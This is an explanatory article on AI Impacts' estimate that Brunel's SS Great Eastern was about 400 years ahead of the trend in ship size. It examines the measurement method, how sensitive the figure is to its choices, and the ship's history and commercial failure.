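# The SS Great Eastern as a discontinuity in ship size

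## What did AI Impacts want to know, and how does it measure a jump?

The SS Great Eastern was an iron steamship, 692 feet (211 metres) long, that the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that at its launch in 1858 it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the ship represented about 400 years of progress at the earlier rate. The group counts it among ten events that advanced some measure of technology by more than a century in one clear step.

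AI Impacts studies the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, after an experiment in using structured arguments to compare philanthropic causes. The group is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. It writes for researchers, policy-makers and philanthropists who fund research. One of its ongoing questions is how much warning people would have before AI became disruptive.

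### Why collect cases of abrupt progress?

Grace made the case for the collection in January 2015, in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, starting with explosives. A weight of explosive that could have blown up one tree stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little more than three in the 1930s. A decade later, the same weight of the first nuclear weapons could have blown up about nine thousand. Grace estimated that this leap equaled roughly 6,000 years of earlier progress.

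Some observers expected AI to make a leap of the same kind. They pointed out that a single good idea can transform software, and that using a new algorithm doesn't require building a factory. Intelligence might also rest on a few simple principles, and AI systems that could write software might speed up their own improvement. Grace also looked for evidence in the history of other technologies.

The answer would also affect which other evidence is useful. If AI advances gradually, a forecaster can measure the current pace and the distance left to go, or watch how quickly automation replaces workers. These indicators are much less informative if the remaining progress may come all at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also argues that advanced AI arriving in a large leap would be more likely to surprise people, to come sooner than they had predicted and to shift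 power sharply.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separates the question of how often technologies jump in general from the question of whether AI differs from other technologies in some way that makes a jump more likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human breadth.) Old ships, bridges and guns are mainly evidence about the first question, although the researchers also hoped to learn the circumstances in which jumps happen.

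In August of that year, AI Impacts (2015) knew of only two examples: nuclear weapons, and the high-temperature superconductors of the 1980s, which lose all electrical resistance at much higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. It offered between $50 and $500 for each good new example. The researchers also asked on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google's images for graphs with abrupt jumps. They ended up with around ninety suggestions. Because they were looking for leaps, the cases they studied are not a random sample of technologies.

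Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the investigation's primary authors. Methods varied in the early years, and in 2019 the group tried to make them consistent across all the cases. The page on ship size appeared in December 2019, followed by Grace's summary of the whole project in April 2020. The ship-size page was revised in October 2022. Most of it is about Royal Navy warships. The researchers came across the Great Eastern, a civilian ship, while investigating something else.

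### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the new level came than it would have on the old trend. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large one is 100 years or more.

A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. The label is useful because many trends are short, noisy or full of gaps, so a new point will miss almost any line drawn through the old ones. For example, the Meidum Pyramid in Egypt was more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend in structure heights, but Grace did not class it as robust because the Pyramid of Djoser had just broken the old trend and it was unclear what should follow. The Great Eastern is classed as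 robust.

### From records to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows.

1. The researchers choose a measure. Even for a machine as simple as the cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton, they could count cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning or the number of injuries. What data they could find decided a good deal.
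2. They keep the record-breaking points, meaning the best known example at each date. Doubtful figures go in at the cautious end: if something measured between 10 and 12 units, they enter 10, and if an advance came at some time between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015.
3. They judge the shape of the trend before each new record. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend grows by the same percentage every year.
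4. They take the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that trend.
5. They work out how many years the trend would have needed, at that rate, to make the progress that the new record made.
6. They subtract the years that had actually passed since the last record.

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

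In symbols, for a linear trend:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ r − t

and for an exponential one:

discontinuity = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ g − t

Here t is the number of years since the last record, r is the average yearly gain in units, and g is the average yearly gain in the natural logarithm (ln) of the measure. The choice between a linear and an exponential trend changes the result even in the small example. At a level of 600, a gain of 2 units a year is growth of a third of one percent. If that percentage stayed constant, the trend would get from 600 to 800 in about 86 years, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81. The difference is much greater for very big leaps. Grace's figure of 6,000 years for nuclear weapons comes from counting doublings. The power of explosives by weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven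 times at once. A linear trend would have given a far larger number of years.

Subtracting the elapsed years excludes progress that only catches up with the expected trend. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once, the result is zero.

The size of a discontinuity in years depends as much on how slow the old trend was as on how big the new step is. The Washington Monument, for example, meets the definition of a large discontinuity, although it raised the record height by only 6 percent. AI Impacts' series of record structure heights runs from 5 metres in about 10,000 BC to 160 metres for Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, an average gain of about 1.4 centimetres a year. The monument reached 169.3 metres in 1884. The extra 9.3 metres equal about 680 years of progress at that rate, and 573 years had passed, which leaves a discontinuity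 of 106 years. The monument is not on Grace's list of robust cases.

### Where judgement comes in

The arithmetic is simple, and most possible disagreements are about what goes into it. The researchers decide which points can count as discontinuities. They exclude any point with fewer than two predecessors, because it has no trend to depart from, and usually exclude a point whose predecessors are probably missing from the data.

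AI Impacts researchers also judge the shape of a trend by eye. They expect trends to be linear or exponential "unless they are very clearly something else", and do not generally look for curves that fit better. If a curve does not bend upwards they tend to treat it as linear, and in ambiguous cases they lean towards exponential. They also choose where a trend begins. If progress was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they may measure a record set in 1992 against the steep period alone. They conclude that a faster period has begun after two jumps in a row, but not after one.

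AI Impacts calculates a trend's average rate from its first and last points alone, rather than fitting a line through all the points, so the starting point has more influence than it would in some other methods. The researchers rely on having picked a period whose average rate is a reasonable predictor of the next year's change.

Grace wrote that the robust labels were assigned "according to my judgment". Grace also called much of the data somewhat unreliable and expected more work to lead to many small corrections, but would have been surprised if the list of ten large, robust cases gained or lost more than three entries.

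### Three ways to measure a ship

A ship's size depends on how it is measured. The Great Eastern is 22,990, 32,160 or 18,915 tons by three common measures, each of which defines "ton" differently.

The lowest-quality measure has the longest history. Builder's old measurement, or BOM, is an English estimate of cargo capacity that was in use from about 1650 to 1849. It needs only the ship's length and its beam, the width at the widest point. The Naval Marine Archive, a Canadian collection, gives the rule of 1773, with both dimensions in feet:

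BOM = (length − 3/5 × beam) × beam × (beam ÷ 2) ÷ 94

AI Impacts used a length of 692 feet and a beam of 82 feet. Subtracting three-fifths of the beam, or 49.2 feet, from the length leaves 642.8 feet. Multiplying that by the beam (82) and then by half the beam (41) gives about 2,161,000, and dividing by 94 gives 22,990 tons.

Strictly, the length should be measured along the keel, from the forward perpendicular (a vertical line at the bow) to the sternpost, but 692 feet was the length of the upper deck. History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications reports that the builder's contract of December 1853 specified 680 feet between perpendiculars and a beam of 83 feet. Those dimensions give about 23,090 tons, a difference of less than half a percent, so it matters little which length one uses.

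The missing depth is a more serious fault, because two ships of equal length and beam have the same BOM however deep they are. An English rule of 1694 used the actual depth of the hold, but Naval Marine Archive records that a later rule replaced it with half the breadth. The formula therefore uses a depth of 41 feet for the Great Eastern, although the contract called for a hull 58 feet deep. BOM is even less accurate for steamships, because they were longer for their width than sailing ships, and engines, boilers and coal filled much of the space counted as room for cargo. AI Impacts notes that BOM seems to become a less accurate guide to capacity after 1860, but used it because it had data for that measure.

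Displacement is the ship's weight, which equals the weight of the water that the hull pushes aside. It avoids the problem of hull shape, but it does not measure usable space. Armour and guns add to it just as cargo does, which makes comparing a passenger ship with warships awkward. It also changes with loading. AI Impacts took 32,160 tons for the Great Eastern from Wikipedia, whereas Shipping Wonders of the World gives 27,384 tons, about 15 percent less. The figures for the older warships in the comparison are even less certain, because few people recorded displacement at the time and some of the figures are later estimates.

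Gross tonnage measures the volume a ship encloses, at one ton per 100 cubic feet, so the Great Eastern's 18,915 gross tons equal nearly 1.9 million cubic feet. Surveyors measured the actual interior, so the figure reflects the depth that BOM leaves out. It includes engine rooms and coal bunkers as well as space for passengers and cargo, and it does not measure weight. Gross tonnage also has too short a history to supply a long trend, because Britain introduced the system in 1849 and made it law in 1854, only four years before the launch. AI Impacts calculated the ship's discontinuity in BOM and in displacement instead.

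## How large was the jump, and does the figure hold?

AI Impacts had no long series of record sizes for ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy. The navy had a lasting reason to build bigger ships, because they carried more guns and were harder to sink. Battles in the age of sail were usually slow exchanges of fire between two opposing lines, in which each ship had to fight whichever enemy lay opposite. Ships powerful enough to do this were called ships of the line, and the largest class was the first-rate.

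### The navy's largest ships, 1637 to 1876

The sizes come from a Wikipedia chart by the contributors Toddy1 and Morn The Gorn. AI Impacts spot-checked the data but did not vet them thoroughly. The series begins in 1637 with the Sovereign of the Seas, at 1,522 tons BOM (builder's old measurement), and ends in 1876 with the Inflexible, at 8,946 tons. In between, 23 other ships set a new record. The record rose by only 72 percent in the 178 years to 1815, then more than tripled in the next 61 years.

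The researchers treated growth in BOM as linear through 1804 and exponential afterwards. For displacement, they put the change at 1795. Five ships were more than ten years ahead of the trend on both measures.

| Ship | Year | BOM (tons) | Years ahead | Displacement (tons) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernia | 1804 | 2,530 | 25 | 4,200 | 17 |
| Queen | 1839 | 3,104 | 41 | 5,100 | 35 |
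| Duke of Wellington | 1852 | 3,759 | 41 | 5,829 | 25 |
| Warrior | 1860 | 6,039 | 77 | 9,180 | 59 |
| Minotaur | 1863 | 6,643 | 13 | 10,690 | 23 |

The Warrior made the biggest jump. It and its sister ship were the first armoured warships with iron hulls, and AI Impacts thinks it likely that iron allowed the greater size. Because BOM ignores depth, a change in hull shape could have produced a false jump. AI Impacts therefore looked up displacements for some ships of 1850 to 1860 and found the jump there too. It also searched briefly for foreign warships, such as French ones, that would have filled the gap before the Warrior, and found none.

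The earlier jumps are less dramatic. The researchers did not find very different technology in the Hibernia or the Queen. The Duke of Wellington was still under construction when the navy announced a crash programme to build a steam-driven battle fleet, so shipwrights cut the hull apart in two places and lengthened it by 30 feet to fit the engines.

AI Impacts made a few small errors in its presentation. It mentions ten BOM discontinuities above a table that lists eleven. The extra one is probably the Britannia of 1762, which was about 9.6 years ahead and reaches ten years only by rounding. The table also dates the Inflexible to 1867 instead of 1876. Its 33-year jump fits only the later date, since 1867 would give 42 years. The displacement table lists the 7,000-ton ship of 1860 as the Victoria, but it was the Howe. These errors don't affect the result for the Great Eastern, which depends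 only on naval records up to 1855.

### Where 416 years comes from

AI Impacts found that the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the naval trend in builder's old measurement (BOM), at 22,990 tons, and 407 years ahead in displacement, at 32,160 tons.

The first figure, 416 years, is easy to reproduce. The last naval record before 1858 was the Marlborough's, at 3,853 tons in 1855. Growth from 1,522 tons to 3,853 over 218 years is about 0.43 percent a year. The Great Eastern was nearly six times the Marlborough's size, an increase that would take 419 years at that rate. It came three years after the Marlborough, so it was 416 years ahead of the trend.

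ln(3,853 ÷ 1,522) ÷ 218 = 0.00426

ln(22,990 ÷ 3,853) ÷ 0.00426 − 3 = 416

The same steps give 407 years for displacement, where the naval record rose from 2,500 tons in 1637 to 6,065 in 1855.

Errors in the size of the Great Eastern would not change the jump much. With the lower displacement of 27,384 tons that Shipping Wonders of the World gives, the jump is still 368 years. The BOM formula may overestimate a ship's tonnage if one enters its full length. For the Warrior, a length of 420 feet and a beam of 58 feet give 6,893 tons, 14 percent above the figure in the naval data. An overestimate of that size for the Great Eastern would account for about 31 years of the jump.

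The starting year matters far more. AI Impacts describes the exponential trend as following a linear one that ended in 1804, but the 416-year figure results only if the growth rate is measured from 1637, which brings more than a century and a half of slow growth into the average. In the table below, the first row is AI Impacts' own result, and the other rows apply the same formula to the same ships from later starting years.

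| Growth measured from | BOM growth per year | Jump in BOM | Displacement growth per year | Jump in displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1637 | 0.43% | 416 years | 0.41% | 407 years |
| 1804 | 0.83% | 214 years | 0.72% | 229 years |
| 1832 | 1.57% | 112 years | 1.31% | 126 years |
| 1839 | 1.36% | 129 years | 1.09% | 151 years |

If the Duke of Wellington of 1852 replaces the Marlborough as the last record, the BOM results are about 213 years from 1804 and 117 years from 1839.

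There is a good case for one of the later starting years. The Queen and the Duke of Wellington were successive records that each came 41 years early, which meets AI Impacts' own test for a new, faster period. Later warships also suggest that the long average was too low, since six of the nine naval records after 1832 were more than ten years ahead of it. But a late start leaves very few ships to define the trend. Only four set BOM records between 1832 and 1855, so a single unusual ship can change the rate considerably.

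The exponential trend was the more cautious choice, because a linear trend would have made the jump look larger. The record size for naval ships grew by less than 11 tons a year on average between 1637 and 1855, and at that pace the Great Eastern was nearly 1,800 years early.

### Can warships stand in for all ships?

A civilian ship might be far ahead of the navy without being far ahead of other civilian ships. AI Impacts (2019) addresses this by comparing the size record for all ships with the navy's record. The overall record includes the navy's ships, so it can never be lower than the navy's. If the two were almost equal just before 1858, the overall record cannot have risen much more steeply on average than the navy's, because it started at least as high and finished at nearly the same point.

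The RMS Persia, an Atlantic liner of 1855, is the evidence that the largest ship of the line was almost as large as the largest ship of any kind. According to the account AI Impacts relied on, the Persia was the largest ship in the world at the time. AI Impacts puts it at about 4 percent larger than the biggest ship of the line. By the BOM formula it was 3,996 tons. If the overall record rose from the Sovereign of the Seas' 1,522 tons in 1637 to the Persia's size, it grew about 0.44 percent a year and the Great Eastern was 392 years early. If some merchant ship of 1637 was larger than the Sovereign of the Seas, the overall record grew more slowly and the jump was bigger.

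The argument is weaker over short periods, because the extra 4 percent is spread over fewer years. Measured from 1832, growth could be as high as 1.73 percent a year. The jump could then be as small as 99 years, just under the threshold for a large discontinuity.

AI Impacts also missed at least one ship larger than the Persia from the years just before 1858, which weakens the argument. The American clipper Great Republic of 1853 measured 4,555 gross tons, against 3,414 for the Persia. The Great Republic's BOM tonnage is uncertain. If it was 4,555 tons, the Great Eastern's jump falls to about 314 years. If the Great Republic was a third larger than the Persia in BOM, as it was in gross tonnage, the jump falls to about 247 years.

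The premise about the Persia is wrong, but the error is too small to remove the jump. If growth is measured from 1637, a ship launched in 1857 would have needed to be about 9,800 tons BOM to reduce the Great Eastern's jump to less than 100 years of growth. A ship that size, nearly two and a half times as large as the Persia, is very unlikely to have been overlooked.

### Passenger steamers alone

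Passenger steamers are arguably a closer comparison than warships, and they had been growing much faster. Brunel's first Atlantic steamer, the Great Western, entered service in 1838. It is usually listed at 1,700 gross tons, although Sward's *Dimensions of Notable Ocean Liners and Cruise Ships* gives 1,340. The Persia entered service in 1856 at 3,414 gross tons. That is growth of roughly 4 percent a year from the higher 1838 figure, or 5 percent from the lower one.

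At those rates, the Great Eastern, at 18,915 gross tons, was about 42 or 31 years early. The 42-year estimate is better, because Sward also mistakenly gives the Great Western the Great Eastern's beam of 82 feet. By either estimate, the jump is moderate on this trend.

This trend is a poor one to extrapolate, though, because it covers only 18 years and began when steamers were much smaller than other ships. The Great Western displaced about 2,300 tons, when the navy's largest ship displaced about 4,500. So part of the growth was steamers catching up with sizes that sailing ships had already reached.

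Most of the growth also came in the first few years. Brunel's second steamer, the Great Britain, was 3,270 gross tons in 1843. Fourteen years later the largest passenger steamer, the Adriatic, was only 3,670. That is growth of 0.8 percent a year, and on that trend the Great Eastern was about 198 years early. A trend that starts five years earlier puts it about 40 years early.

### Why a study of length gives 41 years

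Nuño Sempere studied the same ship separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and reported a discontinuity of 41 years. Sempere used length instead of tonnage, working mainly from a list of European passenger ships since the early nineteenth century and checking against a list of large sailing vessels. At 211 metres, the Great Eastern was almost twice as long as the ships before it. The 41 years run from 1858 to 1899, when the Oceanic became the first ship to exceed its length.

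How long the Great Eastern's record lasted depends on what shipbuilders did after 1858, while AI Impacts' measure depends on how fast ships had been growing before then. The two would have roughly agreed if growth had continued at its old rate, but it sped up. At the old rate of 0.43 percent a year, the naval record would not have reached the Great Eastern's size in Builder's Old Measurement (BOM) until about 2274.

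AI Impacts' method can also be applied to length. The Great Western was 235 feet long in 1838, and the Persia was 398 feet long in 1856. If length had kept growing at the same percentage rate, a 692-foot ship would have appeared only about 17 years after the Great Eastern's launch. A record can therefore last much longer than the number of years by which the ship was ahead of the trend, if other builders have little reason to compete.

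Sempere left ancient ships out of the length data because their sizes are badly recorded, but does mention the Thalamegos of about 200 BC, at 115 metres, as longer than any ship in Europe until the Great Eastern. The Persia was longer, at 121 metres. Sempere also cautions that the Great Eastern came up as an example because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such jumps happen.

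### A curve on which the jump almost disappears

A larger challenge to the 400-year figure comes from AI Impacts itself. Growth in warship size kept accelerating, and the researchers found that a hyperbola seemed to fit it well. On a hyperbolic trend, growth speeds up so much that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The formula they used for BOM was:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

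Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. Dividing 1 by the cube of each record tonnage gives values that fall roughly on a straight line over time. As that line approaches zero, the corresponding tonnage grows without limit. A line through the values for the 1637 and 1855 records reaches zero in 1869.

On this curve none of the warships was more than ten years early, and the Great Eastern was only 11 years early in BOM and 13 in displacement. As Grace pointed out, 11 or 13 years doesn't sound like much, but the jumps could hardly have been bigger on this measure. The BOM curve reaches infinity about 11 years after 1858, so no ship that year could have been earlier than that. This close to the limit, the measure barely distinguishes between very large ships. A ship twice the size of the Marlborough would have been 9.5 years early, the Great Eastern, at six times the Marlborough's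 size, was 11.25 years early, and an infinitely large ship would have been 11.32 years early.

AI Impacts could not explain why ship sizes would follow a hyperbola, and regards exponential growth as much more common in technology. The result depends heavily on the use of the cube. A hyperbola that uses 1 divided by the tonnage itself reaches infinity in about 1997, and makes the Great Eastern about 115 years early. The researchers chose the cube because it gave a fairly straight line, and they could already see the whole series up to 1876.

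The curve would have been less helpful to people living through the trend. A cubic line drawn through the first record and the record of 1701 reaches zero, the point at which ships become infinitely large, in about 1773. Ending the line at the record of 1737 moves that date to 1836, and ending it at the record of 1804 moves it to about 1850. Forecasts made from 1832 to 1855 were steadier, falling between 1866 and 1875. The curve then failed, as the Inflexible was launched seven years after ships should have become infinitely large and was less than 40 percent of the Great Eastern's size in BOM.

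The hyperbola still suggests that growth was speeding up, which is a reason to distrust an average that starts in 1637. It also complicates the label "robust". At nearly six times the naval record, the ship clearly departed from the trend. But the trend itself is harder to call well established, because it looked linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, and a hyperbola fits the whole of it. Grace found that all ten of the project's trends that seemed linear at some points and exponential at others had discontinuities, while trends with one consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of those jumps may come from drawing the wrong curve. For the Great Eastern, the choice of curve and starting year affects the size of the jump in years much more than the case that something unusual happened. A figure of 100 to 200 years, based on naval growth in the decades before the launch,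 is easier to defend than 400.

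## Why was one ship so large, and why did none match it for forty years?

Brunel first sketched the ship in March 1852, as a steamer about 600 feet long and 65 feet wide. Steamers on the routes to India and Australia refuelled at a series of ports, which was slow and expensive. A ship that carried all its own coal could skip those stops.

Brunel explained the plan in letters and memoranda, and his son Isambard printed many of them in an 1870 biography. SS Great Britain (2021), the museum that looks after Brunel's second steamer, calls the book a standard source but warns that it promotes Brunel at the expense of others.

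### Why a bigger ship needs less coal per ton

The plan rested on Brunel's argument from the 1830s that a larger ship could steam further without refuelling, because capacity grows with the cube of a ship's dimensions but the water's resistance grows only with about the square. He was replying to the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner, who told a meeting in Bristol in August 1836 that a steamer could travel only about 2,000 miles without refuelling, not far enough to reach New York directly. Lardner assumed that a ship's engines and coal consumption had to grow in proportion to its capacity, so a big ship could go no further than a small one. In April 1838 the Great Western steamed from Bristol to New York and arrived with nearly 200 tons of coal left.

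Doubling a ship's length, width and depth gives it eight times the capacity (2 × 2 × 2) but only four times the hull area in contact with the water (2 × 2). At the same speed, the resistance is about four times as great, so the ship burns about four times as much coal per mile. Because it carries eight times the load, it uses about half as much coal per ton carried.

The share of a ship's capacity that its coal takes up is therefore proportional to:

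(L² × D) ÷ L³ = D ÷ L

L is the ship's length, with width and depth in proportion, and D is the distance between coaling stops. A ship twice as large in every dimension can go twice as far with the same share of its capacity used for coal.

The Great Eastern displaced about 27,400 tons at a draught of 30 feet, nearly 12 times as much as the Great Western. By Brunel's rule, it would burn about 5.2 times as much coal per mile at the same speed, or 44 percent as much per ton of displacement. But if displacement is a fair guide to capacity, a Great Eastern less than 44 percent full would burn more coal per ton carried than a full Great Western.

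Brunel told the shipbuilder John Scott Russell that a 700-foot ship would need about a sixth more iron than a 600-foot ship of the same displacement and strength.

### How the route set the size

Brunel chose the voyage first and then looked for the smallest ship that could make it. In July 1852 he asked for a displacement of at least 21,000 tons on a draught of 24 feet, because the ship had to leave the Hooghly, the river below Calcutta, with enough coal to get home. Captains and pilots disagreed about whether even 24 feet was safe. With the draught limited, extra capacity had to come from length and width. By March 1853 Brunel had worked out the costs of four versions between 609 and 730 feet long. A committee of directors compared them and chose the 663-foot version. The final design was slightly longer.

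This helps explain why the increase in size came all at once. A ship slightly larger than its rivals would still have had to stop for coal, so it would have gained only part of the benefit. Brunel had proposed an intermediate step in 1851, when he advised the Australian Mail Company to buy ships of 5,000 to 6,000 tons that would refuel only at the Cape of Good Hope. Some of its directors refused to consider ships that big.

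The Eastern Steam Navigation Company was more receptive, partly because it had no other work. As History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications explains, it needed a government mail contract for its planned eastern service to be profitable, but in March 1852 the government chose its rival P&O, which had bid higher. In June Brunel told the directors that his ships could carry twice as many passengers as an existing line in about half the time, for the same capital and fuel bill. They agreed, and planned to build at least two. Selling the shares took more than a year. Brunel later wrote that he had persuaded more than half the directors to join, and felt responsible to the holders of nearly half the capital.

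### What made it possible to build

A wooden ship could not have been as long as the Great Eastern. Waves bend a hull by lifting first its middle and then its ends. The strain increases with length and pulls open the seams between a wooden ship's timbers. According to a history of wooden shipbuilding quoted by AI Impacts, even the biggest wooden battleships and motorships were no more than 340 feet long. The British frigates Mersey and Orlando, built in 1858, were about 335 feet long and too weak for their length. The Orlando showed signs of structural failure after crossing the Atlantic in 1863.

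Iron removed that limit, but it was not new. The Persia had an iron hull, and the Great Britain already had one in 1843. Iron explains how ships could grow beyond 340 feet, but not why one ship was so much longer than the Persia.

The arrangement of the iron was more original. Brunel designed the hull as a girder, like the iron tubes of the Britannia railway bridge in Wales. The bottom had two skins nearly three feet apart, with plates running lengthwise between them, and the upper deck had a similar structure. Two lengthwise bulkheads (internal walls), each 350 feet long, connected the deck to the bottom. Other bulkheads across the ship divided it into watertight compartments. Brunel calculated that nearly 20 percent of the weight of ordinary iron ships went into frames that made assembly easier but added little strength. One small change to the Great Eastern's plating saved 40 tons of iron,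 which he valued at £1,200 in building costs and at least £3,000 a year in extra freight.

Brunel did not believe a single propeller or paddle shaft could transmit enough power, so he used both. Ten boilers supplied separate engines for a 24-foot propeller and paddle wheels 56 feet across. The ship also had six masts for sails.

### From passenger liner to scrap

Ramold (2023), in *Brunel's SS Great Eastern*, reports that Brunel estimated the cost at £500,000, Russell bid only £370,000, and the final bill was £750,000. Other accounts give a higher final cost. Money problems stopped work for about three months in 1856.

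The launch added to the cost. On a normal slipway the bow would have stood about 40 feet higher than the stern, and the stern would have needed very deep water, so Russell built the ship side-on to the Thames. A launch attempt on 3 November 1857 killed two men, and the ship stuck on the slipway. Brunel's team spent almost three months pushing it towards the water and floated it on 31 January 1858. The expense ruined the Eastern Steam Navigation Company, whose investors lost about $3 million, or roughly £600,000.

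A new company bought the unfinished ship and planned to start with voyages to America. It reduced the space for coal, although the ship had been made so large in order to carry coal for the eastern voyage. In September 1859 a steam explosion on the way to Weymouth killed five of the crew. Brunel, already ill after a stroke, died a few days later.

The Great Eastern began its first Atlantic voyage on 17 June 1860 with 35 paying passengers and 418 crew, though it had room for 4,000 passengers. According to the account that AI Impacts quotes, the American venture cost $72,000 to run and brought in $120,000, far below the forecast of $700,000. The account also puts the company's interest at $5,000 a day. That is probably too high, because it would come to $1.8 million a year, about half of what the ship had cost on Ramold's figure. Brunel had expected interest and other fixed costs of at least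 £200 a day, or roughly $1,000. Even at $1,000 a day, the $48,000 left after running costs would have covered these costs for only about seven weeks.

Some later voyages went better. In 1861 the ship carried more than 2,000 soldiers to Quebec in a record 8 days and 6 hours. That September a storm tore off both paddle wheels and broke the rudder, which cost the owners about $300,000 in damage and lost revenue. In July 1862 the ship brought 500 passengers and 8,000 tons of food to Liverpool and earned $225,000 before costs. The next month it hit a rock, which ended that recovery, and it stopped regular Atlantic service in 1863. Four of the company's directors bought it at auction in 1864 for $125,000, a small fraction of what it had cost to build.

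The new owners hired it out to lay telegraph cables, which suited it much better. Its first attempt to lay one across the Atlantic failed in 1865 when the cable broke, but engineers on the expedition reported that the ship's size and steadiness made cable-laying safe in any weather. In July 1866 the Great Eastern completed the first lasting transatlantic cable, then recovered the broken one and finished that too. It laid cables until the 1870s, when a purpose-built cable ship, the Faraday, entered service. After years of idleness it became a floating showground and an advertisement for a Liverpool department store. It was sold for scrap in 1888 for £16,000 and took 18 months to break up.

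Its records lasted much longer than its career as a liner.

| Measure | Great Eastern | First ship to exceed it | Year | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 692 feet | Oceanic | 1899 | 41 |
| Gross tonnage | 18,915 | Celtic | 1901 | 43 |
| Passenger capacity | 4,000 | Imperator | 1913 | 55 |

### Why nobody built another

Other ships kept growing after 1858. Passenger steamers grew by about 4 percent a year between the Persia and the Celtic, which was about 21,000 gross tons. That was close to their average rate before 1856, and it is enough to explain a gap of about forty years without any special obstacle to shipbuilding. It does not explain why no shipowner tried another such jump in size.

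Weak demand is the best-supported explanation. Brunel told the directors in 1852 that only the demand for freight and the state of the ports limited a ship's size. Grace quotes the historian Angus Buchanan, who wrote that there was never enough traffic to put the ship on the eastern route. Ramold agrees that the idea was "simply too early", because the market for travel and freight on this scale did not exist until about 1900.

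The ship never ran to the East as a liner, however, so its owners never tested that market. Lebiedowski (2005) says in a history thesis, *The Technological Origins of the Modern Ocean Liners*, that the sources do not record why it was never used for its intended Australian service. The shortage of eastern traffic is therefore a historian's judgement, unlike the empty cabins on the Atlantic, which are documented. Those cabins were empty partly because the owners concentrated on upper- and middle-class passengers and did not try to carry large numbers of emigrants.

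Ports were also a problem. The ship hit the rock in 1862 because its captain had avoided the shallow approach to New York at Sandy Hook by going through Long Island Sound. The rock tore a hole 83 feet long in the outer skin. No dry dock in the world was large enough, so workers fixed a watertight chamber to the side of the hull and made the repairs inside it, which took months and cost $350,000. Any second ship of that size would have faced the same difficulty. But small docks may have been as much a result of the lack of giant ships as a cause of it, since ports could adapt when they expected business. Portland, Maine, spent $125,000 on a pier for the Great Eastern, although the ship went to New York instead.

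Better engines and more coaling stations would have weakened the case for a giant ship. By Brunel's rule, if engines burn half as much coal per mile, a ship half as long, with one-eighth of the capacity, can make the same voyage with the same share of its space used for coal. A coaling stop halfway has the same effect. Steamers already had such stops in 1852. By 1870, several fuel-saving methods that Brunel had wanted, such as heating the steam just before it entered the cylinders, were in general use. Shipowners could plausibly have served the East more cheaply with ordinary ships, but that is an inference from the engineering, and confirming it would require the coal bills and freight earnings of rival lines.

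The Suez Canal opened in 1869, six years after the Great Eastern's regular Atlantic service ended, so it is a poor explanation for the ship's failure and cannot explain why nobody copied the ship in the 1860s. It probably discouraged later copies for the eastern trade, because it shortened the route and the Great Eastern could not pass through it. But the Oceanic and the Celtic were built for the Atlantic, where the canal made no difference.

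Investors had good reason to be wary, since the first company failed before the ship was finished and the second went bankrupt in 1864. Later shipowners presumably knew about these losses, but any effect on their decisions is also an inference.

Some historians blame the technology instead. Lebiedowski quotes James Dugan, who wrote a popular history of the ship, as saying that Brunel and Russell built it "before there was power and technology to run one". Lebiedowski disagrees and blames bad management, a run of accidents that frightened passengers away, and an unheated iron hull that was too cold for the North Atlantic. The ship was too early for the market more than for the technology. Its performance supports Lebiedowski on the engineering, since it averaged about 14 knots on two Atlantic crossings and its double hull kept it afloat after the collision in 1862.

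### How much was due to Brunel?

AI Impacts attributes the jump to "some combination of technological innovation and poor financial decisions". In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere suggests the ship may show that one person can cause a sizeable jump by experimenting or ignoring economic incentives.

Brunel was certainly hard to replace. He recruited many of the investors, and in 1854 he told the company that he could not work under anyone's supervision. But he also considered economic incentives. In his reports he compared fuel bills, capital costs and expected receipts, and a committee of directors checked the comparison before choosing a size. His mistake was to expect far more business than the ship ever got.

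Brunel also had important help from Russell, who built the hull. Lebiedowski argues that Russell's experiments on how hulls move through water strongly influenced its shape. Newspapers at the time often gave Russell most of the credit, which Brunel resented.

Grace's summary overstates Brunel's part in a different way, by saying that he also designed the Warrior, the ironclad behind the largest jump in the naval data, and that it was an earlier ship. The Warrior dates from 1860, two years after the launch of the Great Eastern and a year after Brunel's death. AI Impacts' page on ship size mentions a claim that the Warrior was a "Russell ship". A bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies also lists the design of both ships among the subjects of George Emmerson's 1977 biography of Russell. Naval historians usually credit the Warrior to Isaac Watts, the navy's chief constructor.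 Russell may have influenced the design, but the Warrior is not a second example of Brunel causing a jump.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that many records for the size of ships and buildings came about mainly because someone had the means and the desire to build something large, and suitable materials and methods already existed. Brunel gave conflicting accounts of how novel his ship was. In 1852, when he was trying to win over the directors, he told them that he was proposing nothing more novel than the Great Western had been. But in a private memorandum of 1854, he called the principle of the ship's construction "entirely new".

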